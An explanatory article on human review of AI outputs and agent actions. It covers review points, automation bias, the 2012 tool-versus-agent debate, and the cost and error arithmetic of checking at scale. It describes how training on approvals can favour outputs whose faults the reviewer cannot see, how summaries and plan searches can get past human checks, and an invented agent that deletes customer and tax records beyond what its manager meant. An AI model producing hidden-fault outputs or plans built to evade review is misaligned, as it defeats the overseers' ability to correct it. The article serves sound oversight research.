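# Human review of AI outputs: checking that a system understood the goal and its consequences

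## What it means to check an AI system's work before using it

Human review of AI outputs means that a person examines what an AI system has produced, or is about to do, while they can still accept, change or reject it. A radiologist does this when correcting an AI-drafted scan report before it enters a patient's file, as does a programmer who reads AI-written code before adding it to a product. Much of the thinking on the subject is older than today's AI systems and comes from research on pilots and plant operators working alongside automatic controls.

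Regulators and researchers more often use the wider term human oversight. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors data protection in the EU's own institutions. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors a system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) adds that someone must assign the job deliberately, and that oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. Oversight in this sense includes retraining a model or suspending its use. Human review is the part of oversight that happens after the system has produced an output and before that output takes effect, a period the EDPS describes as a critical window.

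Many of the systems that people now review are AI agents. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) defines a software agent as a system that plans and acts on its own to reach a user's goal, using tools and interacting with its environment. The tools include web browsers, files and command lines, and a task usually takes several steps. This matters for review because an agent may have already changed a database by the time anyone checks its work, whereas a chatbot only produces text and then stops until the user responds.

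### Three questions for the reviewer

A reviewer has to answer three questions that are easy to confuse: whether the output is correct, whether the system did the task the person meant, and what else will follow from using the output.

Suppose a company sells goods online and by telephone, and a manager tells an AI agent to remove inactive customer accounts. The agent takes "inactive" to mean no login for a year and deletes exactly the accounts that fit. A test that compares the deletions with the login dates will pass. But some of the deleted customers order by telephone every month and have never needed to log in, and the manager would not have called them inactive. Deleting the accounts also erased sales records that the company must keep for tax.

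Each answer can change without the others changing. If the agent had counted telephone orders as activity, it would have done what the manager meant but still destroyed tax records that the company has to keep even for former customers. An agent could also understand the purpose but get the date arithmetic wrong.

The questions also call for different evidence. Login dates settle the first. The second requires knowing what the manager wanted and how customers place orders, and the third requires some knowledge of tax rules. None of that knowledge is in the output, so a reviewer who reads only the output, however carefully, will probably approve the deletion. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a proposal for building software around agents, makes a similar division in its two reasons for an agent to call in a person: the action is high-stakes or irreversible, or the person's intention is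 unclear and the agent might spend a lot of effort on the wrong thing.

### Four points at which a person can step in

The usual term for this is "human in the loop", which doesn't specify at what stage the person is involved. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists possible roles, from setting the goal to investigating an incident. For review, the main options are to check the plan, each action, the finished output, or a sample afterwards.

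Plan review means checking what an agent intends to do before it begins. In the invented example, the plan might read "find accounts with no login for 365 days, then delete them". The manager has a fair chance of noticing the word "login" and can correct the plan with one sentence before the agent deletes anything. But the manager cannot see the execution. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* points out that approving a high-level plan gives nobody the chance to catch a wrong value in a low-level command. An agent can also depart from its plan, yet several of the 17 developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent then did.

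Reviewing each action usually means answering permission prompts, each of which asks a person to approve one action by an agent. The agent pauses while the reviewer reads some context and decides, then the software records the decision and the agent continues accordingly. In the example, the prompt would show a delete command containing a date. The manager could still prevent any deletion at this point, but would see only a single step with little context. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) objects that a person who reads "allow this action?" cannot see what authority they are granting. It also treats the right number of prompts as an unsolved problem, since people approve mechanically when there are too many, and when there are too few, a prompt may come after an irreversible step. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds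 that approving every action becomes impossible as agents carry out longer sequences of actions. It recommends placing human decisions at defined points, according to how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is.

A reviewer of the finished output sees the whole result at once. In software, the standard form is the pull request, a proposed change that a person or an agent submits for review before anyone merges it into the product. The reviewer reads a "diff", which shows the lines that changed. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, similarly recommend that agents in general complete a logical unit of work and then show the whole batch, so that the reviewer can judge related actions together. One drawback is that developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues they felt they had to reread all the code after each fix, because the agent might have changed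 something else.

This kind of review can prevent a mistake only if the agent submits its proposal before acting. If the manager receives a list of accounts that the agent proposes to delete, they can search it for a familiar telephone customer. Once the agent reports that the deletion is complete, the manager can recover a wrongly deleted account only if there is a backup. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* calls asking a person after an irreversible act "notification rather than control".

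Checking a sample afterwards protects later items, but strictly speaking it falls outside human review, because the sampled items have already taken effect. Someone at the company might draw fifty deleted accounts, look up their orders, find the telephone customers among them and change the rule before next month's run. Such checks can also reveal patterns that no single case would show, such as a system treating one group of people worse than another. Gaube and colleagues assign the detection of these patterns to a slower layer of oversight that uses data from days or weeks. Mitchell and colleagues suggest comparing an agent's own summary of its work with the raw log of its actions, because the two can differ.

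At any of these points the reviewer needs some way to act on a doubt. The European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces the EU AI Act's article on human oversight as it stood in July 2026. For systems that the Act classes as high-risk, the people in charge of oversight must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard, override or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. *Is a Human in the Loop Enough?*, a University of Kent blog post about automated student services, gives a simpler test, which is whether the person can recognise that the system has got something wrong and has a clear way to put it right. A workflow in which approval takes one click and rejection takes a written justification does badly on the second part of this test.

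### Review as a screening test

A reviewer decides whether to stop each output or let it through, and either decision can be right or wrong, which gives four possible outcomes. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) analyses these outcomes with signal detection theory, a standard account of how people pick out a signal from noise.

| | The output is faulty | The output is sound |
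|---|---|---|
| **The reviewer stops it** | A catch. The *catch rate* is the share of all faulty outputs that end up here. A *planted error*, a known fault that someone inserts on purpose, makes it possible to measure this share. | A false alarm. The *false alarm rate* is the share of all sound outputs that end up here. |
| **The reviewer lets it through** | A miss. The hardest faults to keep out of this box are *silent defects*, which no failed test, error message or visible sign reveals. | A correct acceptance. |

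Neither rate means much alone. A reviewer who rejects everything has a catch rate of 100 per cent and is of no use to anybody. Langer and colleagues therefore separate a reviewer's sensitivity, meaning how well the person can detect errors, from response bias, meaning how readily the person reports an error on a given amount of evidence. Telling reviewers to be stricter changes the bias, and it tends to raise catches and false alarms together. To get more catches without more false alarms, the reviewer has to become better at telling the two kinds of output apart. That may take training or more time, but it may also take information that the reviewer does not have. In the accounts example a stern warning to look harder at the login dates would achieve nothing, and a column showing telephone orders might achieve a good deal. (How the two rates combine with the number of outputs is a matter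 of arithmetic, and at high volume the results can be uncomfortable.)

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) compares silent and visible faults in an experiment where people supervised a coding agent. In one condition, the agent's code was wrong, the automatic checks failed, and a comment pointed to the problem. In another, the code broke a less obvious requirement or failed on an unusual input, but the checks passed. To find that fault, participants had to read the code, reason about the requirements or write a test that targeted it. Oversight counted as effective only if the participant found and fixed the fault, however careful they felt or appeared. Deleting the telephone customers would be a silent defect in the same sense, since the command ran without error and the company may learn of the problem only when a customer calls.

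Planted errors help a team measure how much its reviewers miss. A team that catches ten faults in a month of ordinary work does not know whether there were eleven or a hundred, but if someone has planted twenty, it can count how many of those it caught. Mitchell and colleagues call such errors canaries and suggest that an employer could respond to missed ones with a break, a change of task or retraining. The measurement applies only to the kinds of fault planted, so a reviewer who reliably spots wrong dates may still never consider customers who use the telephone.

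### Automation bias and the ironies of automation

One reason reviewers miss faults is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion instead of looking for evidence. The term comes from aviation research. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots in flight scenarios where they could make two kinds of error. In an omission error, the pilot overlooks a problem because the automatic aid did not report it. In a commission error, the pilot follows the aid without checking other instruments, or even when those instruments contradict it. A reviewer who relies on passing tests risks an omission error, while approving a wrong recommendation is a commission error.

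Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) reported that nearly all the pilots in one trial shut down an engine in response to a false computer message. They later wrote on a questionnaire that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. They knew the right rule but did not apply it, which suggests that telling reviewers about automation bias may not cure it.

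In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial plants and flight decks, Bainbridge (1983) blamed the job more than the person doing it. A designer who thinks human operators are unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves them whatever was too hard to automate. In practice, the operators' job is to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

Taking over from an automated system is hard because skills fade without use. An experienced operator who has spent years watching is no longer skilled at running the plant, but has to step in when it is behaving strangely and requires more skill than usual. The operator also lacks a feel for the current state of the process. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get it.

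Watching a system is no easier. Bainbridge cited studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happened. An alarm can alert operators to problems, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a written log does not ensure that they pay attention either, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

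The most serious irony is that the operator must check a computer that makes these decisions better or faster than a person, which is why the company installed it. The operator therefore cannot verify in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If they look wrong, it is unclear whether to believe the operator or the computer. Bainbridge concluded that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task".

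The paper therefore recommends that automatic systems fail obviously. If a person must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should reach them by methods and at a speed that the person can follow, even when that is technically less efficient. The systems that fail least often may need the most spending on operator training. Bainbridge also advised against making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Planted errors presumably carry some of the same risk, unless reviewers learn afterwards which errors were planted.

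Not all of this applies to reviewing AI outputs. Someone reading a draft contract is not monitoring a dial, and Bainbridge remarked that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure. A person who answers permission prompts all afternoon is much more like the plant operator. Mitchell and colleagues apply the argument directly to AI agents and hold that overseeing them weakens the abilities that oversight requires.

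### Two standards of success

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) names two possible standards for judging whether review has worked. The person and the machine together should do better than the machine alone, or they should do no worse than the person alone.

The same reviewers can pass one standard and fail the other. In the study, 48 physicians and final-year medical students classified heart sounds with the help of an AI system that the researchers made steadily worse. At the start, the AI was right 90 per cent of the time and the assisted participants about 81 per cent, so review failed the first standard. By the end, the AI was wrong every time and the assisted participants were still right about 58 per cent of the time. They were more accurate than the AI but less accurate than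 when they classified the sounds before seeing its answer, so review now passed the first standard and failed the second.

Which standard to use depends on what would happen without the review. If a hospital would otherwise let the AI decide alone, the physician and AI together should do better than the AI alone, which is hard if the AI is very accurate. If the hospital would otherwise rely on its physicians, the pair should do better than the physicians alone, which is hard if the AI is poor. Gaube and colleagues describe a more demanding aim, synergy, in which the pair does better than either could alone. The EDPS warns against assuming that synergy happens automatically whenever a person and a machine work together.

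Both standards, as the heart-sound study applies them, count right and wrong answers and weight every error equally. This is a rough measure for a task with wider consequences. A reviewer who lets through a dozen misspelt customer names but stops the deletion of the tax records would score badly, even though most companies would care far more about the tax records.

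## The theoretical case for human checking and the objections to it

Bainbridge asked how an operator could check a computer that makes better decisions than the operator does. The same difficulty came up in 2012 in an argument about hypothetical AI systems. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a research group that feared an AI system with general abilities might pursue goals of its own. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the part of his critique that bears on review. Karnofsky proposed that such a system could work out the best action and explain it, then leave the decision to a person instead of acting itself.

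### Tool AI and the preview

Karnofsky called this design a tool, as opposed to an agent. Both first calculate which action would score highest on some measure, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool summarises the calculation for a person, including what the action is, what it would probably cause along the way and which other actions scored well. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores several routes and shows the best one, leaving the driver free to change the settings or ignore the advice. Karnofsky thought programmers could separate calculation from execution in most or all modern software, and so could leave the execution out.

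Karnofsky saw no reason to expect deceptive summaries. The program is instructed to calculate and report, not to make the score come true, so misleading people would serve neither instruction. It might misread a question and rank a poor option first, but that would be an ordinary error. If it needed more data, it could recommend collecting them and explain why. Even in the original proposal, Karnofsky expected the amount of checking to shrink, since people could skip some of these reviews once it was clear that the steps worked as intended.

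The standard example comes from a reply of the same year, Stuart Armstrong's *Tools versus agents*. Someone asks an AI system to prevent human suffering, and it finds two plans. One is to kill everybody, and the other is to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. Both satisfy the request as worded. An agent might carry out the first, while a tool would list both and let the person choose the second. The person could not have devised either plan but can easily see that one is monstrous. Armstrong thought even a list of only monstrous plans would be useful, since the developers would learn that the system had misunderstood them and could try again.

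The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) extends the idea to systems that do act. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 15*, a guide written for a reading group on the book, explains Bostrom's terms. A "genie" carries out a command and waits for the next one, and a "sovereign" pursues long-range objectives on its own. Either might have a preview, a description of what it will do before it acts. *From Superinelligence*, a set of reader's notes on the book, mentions a variant in which a genie makes a change in stages and a person reviews each stage. The plan review that today's AI agents offer is a small-scale preview.

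Grace doubted that a preview would help in the cases that matter most. A short description of the future has to leave nearly everything out. If the system has subtly misunderstood its user's values in a way that would ruin the result, it will mention the ruinous detail only if it has some sign that the detail matters. A preview therefore helps when the system has identified a feature that might bother the user but is unsure whether it would. In the inactive accounts example, an agent that has found the telephone orders but is unsure whether they count as activity can ask. If it never looked at telephone orders, its preview will omit them and still seem complete.

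### The summary also needs checking

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, replied to Karnofsky in 2012. His main complaint was that "describe the consequences to the user" is very hard to program, despite being a short phrase in English. Karnofsky had sketched the tool in a few lines of code, and Yudkowsky counted four parts whose workings nobody had explained: understanding what the user wanted, predicting what actions would lead to, finding a good plan without trying every possible one, and explaining that plan.

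The last of these is harder than it sounds. Yudkowsky's example was Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Its full reason for recommending a pawn move is a tree of billions of possible continuations, which nobody can read. A reviewer who gets a shorter answer has to trust whatever process shortened it.

The system could be required to produce only plans that people understand, but someone would have to define a good explanation, and Yudkowsky expected trouble with both obvious definitions. If the score depends on how accurate the user's beliefs turn out to be, a gloomy forecast that comes true because the user believed it will score well. If the score depends on how good the outcome is, a false explanation can score well by leading the user to do what the system has classed as good.

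Armstrong reached a similar view by considering what a person reading a plan could understand. A real plan would consist of steps such as running a certain algorithm, funding a certain laboratory and sending an email to a certain politician, rather than an instruction to "kill all humans", and the reader could not foresee where those steps led. The reviewer would therefore have to rely on a summary, and would be judging that instead of the plan. Armstrong called the ability to summarise "nearly the entirety of the problem". Developers cannot teach it by comparing summaries and choosing the better ones, because they do not know what is being summarised. They could train the system on toy problems and make spot checks, which Armstrong rated as only slightly better than letting an agent run free.

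Some of Karnofsky's defenders replied in the comments under Armstrong's post that a tool only reports which plans have a high score and does not try to achieve one. This seems right for Google Maps, because the length of a road does not depend on how the driver feels about it. But a plan that people must carry out can fail if they dislike it, since they may refuse or give up halfway. A system that searches for plans likely to succeed is therefore also searching for plans that people will like.

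Armstrong saw both an advantage and a danger in this. A plan that began with killing a list of named people would rank low, because those carrying it out would grow suspicious after the first two and stop. That is an advantage over an agent, and it does not require anyone to understand the plan in advance. But the same search would favour plans that nobody wants to stop until it is too late.

It is hard to say how much of this applies to an ordinary AI system. Armstrong assumed a superintelligent one, and a commenter suspected that Karnofsky had something more transparent and much less powerful in mind. In the discussion of Karnofsky's original post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, another commenter thought the risk depended on what the user understands. Driving directions are probably fine, in this view, but big, complicated plans that people follow without knowing why are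 more worrying, and the commenter expected most of the benefit of such a system to come from plans of that kind. The problem of the summary, at least, applies to ordinary systems too, since a manager who reads "removed 4,000 inactive accounts" already depends on an agent's choice of words.

### Is checking easier than producing?

Tool AI depends on people being able to judge plans they could not have made. Jan Leike, who has led alignment research at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, have both defended the more general claim that evaluating work is easier than producing it. Leike's examples include consumer products and academic research. A buyer can compare two phones without being able to build either, and a referee spends far less time on a paper than its authors did. If the claim holds widely, people can supervise systems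 that outperform them at a task, and with AI help they might supervise even more capable ones.

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, objected in 2022 that a biased sample makes checking solutions seem easier than finding them. NP is a class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, and most computer scientists believe that many of these solutions are hard to find. But that only shows that checking is easier among problems selected for being easy to check.

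Wentworth's counterexample was a program that halts, meaning it eventually finishes. Writing one is easy, since a single line that prints "hello" will do. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can check, for every possible program, whether it halts.

A reviewer can partly avoid this problem by accepting only simple programs that obviously halt, such as those that repeat a step a fixed number of times. Bainbridge's advice that a computer should use methods its operator can follow rests on the same idea. A reviewer who takes this approach will reject some good work because it is hard to check.

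Three cases show how far the premise goes.

**A factorisation.** Ask a system for two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, and it answers 83 and 97. Someone searching by hand, dividing by each prime number in turn, would fail 22 times before reaching 83. Checking the answer takes one multiplication. For numbers hundreds of digits long the gap becomes enormous, and the check remains just as conclusive. It also requires no trust, because even a system built to deceive cannot supply wrong factors with the right product. Computer-checked proofs bring much the same advantage to mathematics. (Multiplication does not tell the reviewer whether the number was somebody else's encryption key.)

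Suppose a company asks for a sixty-page report on a possible supplier, and the report contains 300 factual claims. At five minutes a claim, checking them all takes 25 hours. That may well be faster than writing the report, but few managers will set aside that much time. Omissions are a worse problem. All 300 claims could be true even if the report leaves out that the supplier is being sued. To discover this, the reviewer has to search for what a good report would contain, which repeats much of the author's work. Checking a random tenth of the claims would give a fair idea of how many are wrong, but it wouldn't show what is missing.

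**A policy with delayed effects.** Suppose a city asks for a cheaper way to maintain its storm drains, and the system recommends inspecting them every five years instead of every year. The city saves money in the first budget, but any harm appears only in the first severe storm. If the chance of such a storm is 5 per cent in any year, there is about a 60 per cent chance that ten years will pass without one, and the new schedule will look like a success throughout, even if it is unsound. To judge it beforehand, a reviewer must forecast rainfall and blockages, as the system had to. They can check the arithmetic and the sources. They might also try the schedule in one district and measure how quickly the drains silt up, which would give some evidence within a year or two.

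Leike and Wentworth are probably both right about their own examples. The premise holds better for particular properties of an output, such as a product or a citation, than for whole tasks. It is weakest for omissions and delayed effects, where a reviewer would look for wider consequences.

### Why approval favours what looks right

So far we have assumed that the reviewer's decisions don't affect the outputs. In practice, people often choose among several outputs, or developers use approvals to train the next version of a system. In both cases, the reviewer's mistakes affect what arrives for review.

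The mild form occurs when a reviewer picks the best of many drafts. Treat the reviewer's score for each draft as its true quality plus an error:

score = quality + error

The draft with the highest score tends to be good, but its score also tends to overstate its quality. If quality and scoring error vary independently, along bell curves of equal width, a draft that scores ten points above average is on average only five points better than average. The reviewer still gains five points by choosing it, though the score suggested ten.

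Suppose that of every 100 outputs, 80 are sound, 16 have faults the reviewer can see and 4 have faults the reviewer cannot see. The reviewer rejects the 16 and approves the other 84, which cuts the share of faulty outputs from 20 per cent to just under 5 per cent. Training on these approvals can produce a worse result than that.

Developers now train the system to win approval. It could learn to avoid the 16 visible faults, which would leave 96 sound outputs and 4 faulty ones. Or it could learn to make the same faults in a form the reviewer does not notice, which would leave 80 sound outputs and 20 faulty ones. The reviewer approves all 100 in both cases, so the approval records are identical. The second outcome does not require the system to intend deception, because training strengthens whatever behavior wins approval, and outputs with hidden faults win it as reliably as sound ones.

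Mitchell and colleagues expect this to get worse as reviewers tire. A tired person may approve an explanation because it is fluent. If developers count that approval as a success, training can push the system towards confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim, which discourage careful reading. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility, and experiments on models trained for human approval are better evidence of whether it happens.

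Yudkowsky and Christiano argued over the same danger in the comments on Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, an encyclopedia entry about powerful systems that carry out limited orders and can consult their users. Yudkowsky favoured a system that tries to disturb little and reports any large effects it expects, even if people then make many needless checks. Christiano thought it would quickly become impractical to involve a person in every medium- or long-term decision. The alternative was a system that consults the person on a small random share of occasions and otherwise predicts what they would have said. Yudkowsky warned that a strong search might then find a proposal that would kill the person but that they would mistakenly approve. Christiano accepted that something may go wrong if a system optimises its plans to get past the check, but held that nobody should ever build such a system. They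 disagreed about whether designers could avoid the danger.

The argument from selection fails where faking a good output is harder than producing one. For example, training on approvals cannot produce false factors of 8,051 that pass a check by multiplication. The argument also has little force where approvals do not influence the system's later outputs, as when a company reviews each output once and neither trains on the decisions nor lets the agent try again. A company can easily break this second condition without noticing, for instance by letting an agent revise a pull request until somebody accepts it, which also selects for approval.

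A separate measure of quality also weakens the argument. In the invented figures, the two systems that win every approval differ sharply when someone examines the approved outputs more closely or waits to see how they turn out. Mitchell and colleagues accept training on people's preferences as part of oversight only if someone audits the approvals against independent measures of the oversight's quality.

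### Do agents push people out of the loop?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". This challenges Karnofsky's assumption that the judgement of the person using his tool will not get worse over time. An agent produces plans, tool calls and intermediate results faster than its user can read them. Most of its requests are routine, so the user starts judging them quickly and automatically, and finds it hard to switch back to careful thought when a request is unusual. The user's skills also fade, as those of Bainbridge's plant operators did, and a beginner may never acquire them.

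The support for this is uneven. Automation bias is well established, but the paper's evidence for a loss of ability over time comes from users' own reports and early studies, including one that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Extending that finding to people who review an agent's work is plausible, but it is an inference from a different task.

Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while the plan is still unfolding, and that agents are changing too fast for users to form stable habits. The second objection is that better explanations and logs will be enough. They agree that these help, but say that an explanation can be wrong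 and can sway users before they have formed their own opinion. The third is that better-aligned systems will make oversight unnecessary. They answer that much of that alignment comes from training on the preferences of the same people whose judgement is in doubt.

Commercial pressure also works against human review. In the 2012 discussion, a system administrator described writing programs that answer a question and, once they did so reliably, giving them the power to act with as little human input as possible. In *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research*, a blogger who signs as Steve suggested a rule that outsiders could verify, under which the most general AI systems may do nothing except put pixels on a screen. Commenters replied that people who remain technically in the loop may make little difference, and that firms gain speed by removing them, as in high-frequency trading. Steve has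 since added a note that the post does not reflect his current thinking. AI agents are now ordinary products, so the rule would have to undo a common practice.

The best reply to Mitchell and colleagues, which they do not discuss, is that imperfect review can still reduce harm. If a tired reviewer stops three in ten of an agent's harmful actions, review prevents 30 per cent of the harm, assuming the actions are equally harmful and the company would have run the same agent anyway. Review also keeps someone able to refuse further actions. A person who has approved a hundred deletions without reading them can still halt the next one when a customer rings to complain, which is Armstrong's point about stopping a plan partway. This protection helps most when harm builds up in steps, but it doesn't help when a single command does all the damage.

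The reply holds only if the company would run the same agent in the same way with or without a reviewer. If having a reviewer persuades managers to let the agent take twice as many risky actions, 70 per cent of twice the harm gets through, which is 40 per cent more than the original workload would cause with no review. And if Mitchell and colleagues are right about skills, the share of harm that reviewers catch will fall below three in ten.

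They do not conclude that companies should give up on human review. They propose, among other things, that reviewers should regularly do the underlying task without AI, and that nobody should review work whose approval benefits them. The reasons for both proposals also apply to the power to say no. A reviewer who no longer knows how the company's customers place their orders may not understand the complaint on the telephone, and one whose bonus depends on finishing the clean-up has a reason to continue despite the complaint.

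## How the cost and the errors of checking grow with volume

A tired reviewer who stops three in ten of an agent's harmful actions does some good. The benefit of review, the time it takes and the number of false alarms all depend on how many outputs arrive and how many are faulty. Five numbers give a first estimate: the number of outputs (N), the fault rate, or share of outputs that are faulty (e), the catch rate (c), the false alarm rate (f) and the minutes a reviewer spends on each output (t).

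Of the N outputs, N·e are faulty and N·(1 − e) are sound. The catch rate applies to the faulty outputs and the false alarm rate to the sound ones. Suppose there are 10,000 outputs, 2 per cent of them are faulty, and each review takes three minutes. The example uses the catch rate of 44 per cent and the false alarm rate of 10 per cent from *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), which measured both among experts checking an AI system's ratings of teaching videos.

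| Quantity | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Faults caught | N·e·c | 88 |
| Faults missed | N·e·(1 − c) | 112 |
| False alarms | N·(1 − e)·f | 980 |
| Share of stopped outputs that are really faulty | ec / (ec + (1 − e)f) | 8.2% |
| Hours of review | N·t / 60 | 500 |

The 500 hours of checking would take one person twelve and a half forty-hour weeks, or nearly six hours for each fault caught. Checking lowers the fault rate among approved outputs from 2 per cent to about 1.25 per cent. Somebody must also deal with the 1,068 stopped outputs, which takes another 178 hours at ten minutes each. Only about one in twelve of those outputs is faulty.

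An AI system can multiply N in an afternoon, but t depends on how fast people read, so ten times as many outputs need ten times the hours of checking and leave ten times as many faults in use. Hopkins, in *If your AI risk register says ‘human review', send it back*, points out that an organisation can increase the volume, or spread its experienced staff across more systems, while its risk register still says "human review".

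### Rare faults

As AI systems improve, e falls. Users benefit, but each alarm becomes less believable. Here is the same example at three fault rates:

| Fault rate | Faults caught | Faults missed | False alarms | Share of stopped outputs that are faulty | Review hours per fault caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 880 | 1,120 | 800 | 52% | 0.6 |
| 2% | 88 | 112 | 980 | 8% | 5.7 |
| 0.2% | 9 | 11 | 998 | 0.9% | 57 |

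False alarms come from sound outputs, so when the fault rate drops from 2 to 0.2 per cent, the reviewer catches a tenth as many faults but raises about as many false alarms. To keep the same share of alarms correct, the reviewer would have to cut the false alarm rate about tenfold as well.

Automatic checkers also raise many false alarms when errors are rare. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested AI tools that look for invented citations in research papers. At a realistic rate of about 2 per cent invented citations, only one in every six to ten of the best tools' flags was correct. The tools that flagged most freely detected at least 87 per cent of the invented citations, but fewer than one in 35 of their flags was correct.

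The table holds the reviewer's own rates constant, but research suggests that people miss a larger share of the things they are looking for as those things become rarer. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts the experiment that started this line of work, in which misses rose from 7 to 30 per cent when the researchers cut the share of displays containing a target from 50 to 1 per cent.

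*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more inclined to answer "absent", a shift in response bias of 1.8 standard deviations, while their ability to tell targets from other items (sensitivity) hardly changed. As a result, false alarms usually fall as misses rise. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies reported the largest effects, which can be a sign of publication bias.

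Researchers disagree about why people miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked 60 people whether they had been thinking about the search or something else. In most analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses. If that is right, shorter sessions may help reviewers more than reminders about the consequences of a miss.

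*Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) reports the closest experiment to AI review. Participants looked for a T among similar shapes, and a simulated AI system drew a box around any shape it identified as a T. When there was no T and the box was around another shape, participants only had to look inside the box to spot the error. Almost all of them got this right when the system was accurate half the time, but they did significantly worse when it was accurate 95 per cent of the time.

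The evidence for this last effect is thin. Each participant in the 95 per cent condition saw only two such errors, and a larger follow-up experiment found a similar trend that was not statistically significant. Participants' overall accuracy still rose with the system's accuracy, so it would be a mistake to use a worse system to keep reviewers alert. All these studies concern visual search. Someone reading a contract probably shifts in the same direction, but the size of the shift is unknown.

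### Queues

Timing matters as well as total hours. At three minutes a review, one person can complete 20 an hour. If 18 outputs arrive each hour, the reviewer has a tenth of the day to spare, and it might seem that nothing would wait for long. But outputs arrive in bursts and some take longer than others, so a backlog forms in busy spells and a reviewer with little spare time clears it slowly. In the simplest model of a queue, arrivals are random and review times vary widely around their mean. The mean time from an output's arrival to the end of its review is then:

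hours = 1 / (reviews possible per hour − arrivals per hour)

With 18 arrivals an hour, the formula gives a delay of half an hour. With 19.8 it gives five hours, so 10 per cent more work makes the delay ten times as long. At 20 or more, the backlog grows without limit. If the team could complete 22 reviews an hour instead of 20, the five-hour delay would fall to 27 minutes.

*Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses a more general formula in which the wait also grows with the variability of the work. AI assistance can increase that variability, because most drafts need only a short check while a few pass the check with errors and need long repairs later. In one example, a task takes an hour by hand and an average of 51 minutes with AI, including repairs. If a task arrives every two hours on average, the formula gives a wait of about 33 minutes by hand and 42 with AI. AI shortens the wait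 only when more than about three tasks arrive every four hours, because at that rate the manual queue is close to overload.

In the same model, a reviewer should examine a draft only if its apparent risk of error exceeds θ/(κK), where θ is the cost of a unit of reviewer time, including the delay to everything waiting behind, κ is how quickly checking removes errors, and K is the loss from an error that escapes. A longer queue raises θ and therefore the threshold. In a worked case where risky drafts became more common, the threshold rose from about 11 to 33 per cent. Even a reviewer who is neither lazy nor biased would therefore skip more drafts when more of them are risky. Bartolucci and Vivo predict this for a rational reviewer, but did not observe real reviewers.

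An employer can protect reviewers by capping their hours. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) shows that a cap of, say, 100 hours a week limits their workload but not the backlog. The expected delay is the backlog divided by the number of reviews completed per hour, so with 600 outputs waiting and 20 reviewed an hour, a new output would wait about 30 working hours.

### A second reviewer

If two people check every output and either can stop it, a fault gets through only when both miss it. When their errors are independent, the share of faults missed falls from 1 − c to (1 − c)². In the worked example, it falls from 56 to about 31 per cent, so 63 faults get through instead of 112. But the second reviewer also increases false alarms from 980 to 1,862 and nearly doubles the hours spent on review.

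It is a strong assumption that reviewers miss faults independently, because a fault that one person overlooks tends to be hard for the next person too. Suppose half of the 200 faults are visible and each reviewer catches 88 per cent of those, while the other half are silent defects that nobody catches. The average catch rate is still 44 per cent, but two reviewers together now miss about 101 faults, so the second one spends hundreds of hours to catch about 11 more.

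Reviewers can also lose their independence by seeing each other's work. Hospitals often require two nurses to check a medicine. According to *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, observers found that nurses carried out more than 90 per cent of the required double checks, but only about 1 per cent were fully independent. In most checks, the first nurse's information or behaviour influenced the second, and these checks did not significantly reduce medication errors. An AI second reviewer may not be independent either, because AI systems can share blind spots.

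### Samples and planted errors

A team that cannot check every output can check a random sample. If a sample of 300 contains no faults, the team can be 95 per cent confident that the fault rate is below about 1 per cent. If the rate were 1 per cent, the chance of drawing 300 faultless outputs in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or just under 5 per cent. For k faultless outputs, the exact upper bound on the fault rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/k), which is close to 3/k. At three minutes per output, checking the sample takes 15 hours, compared with 500 hours for the full set.

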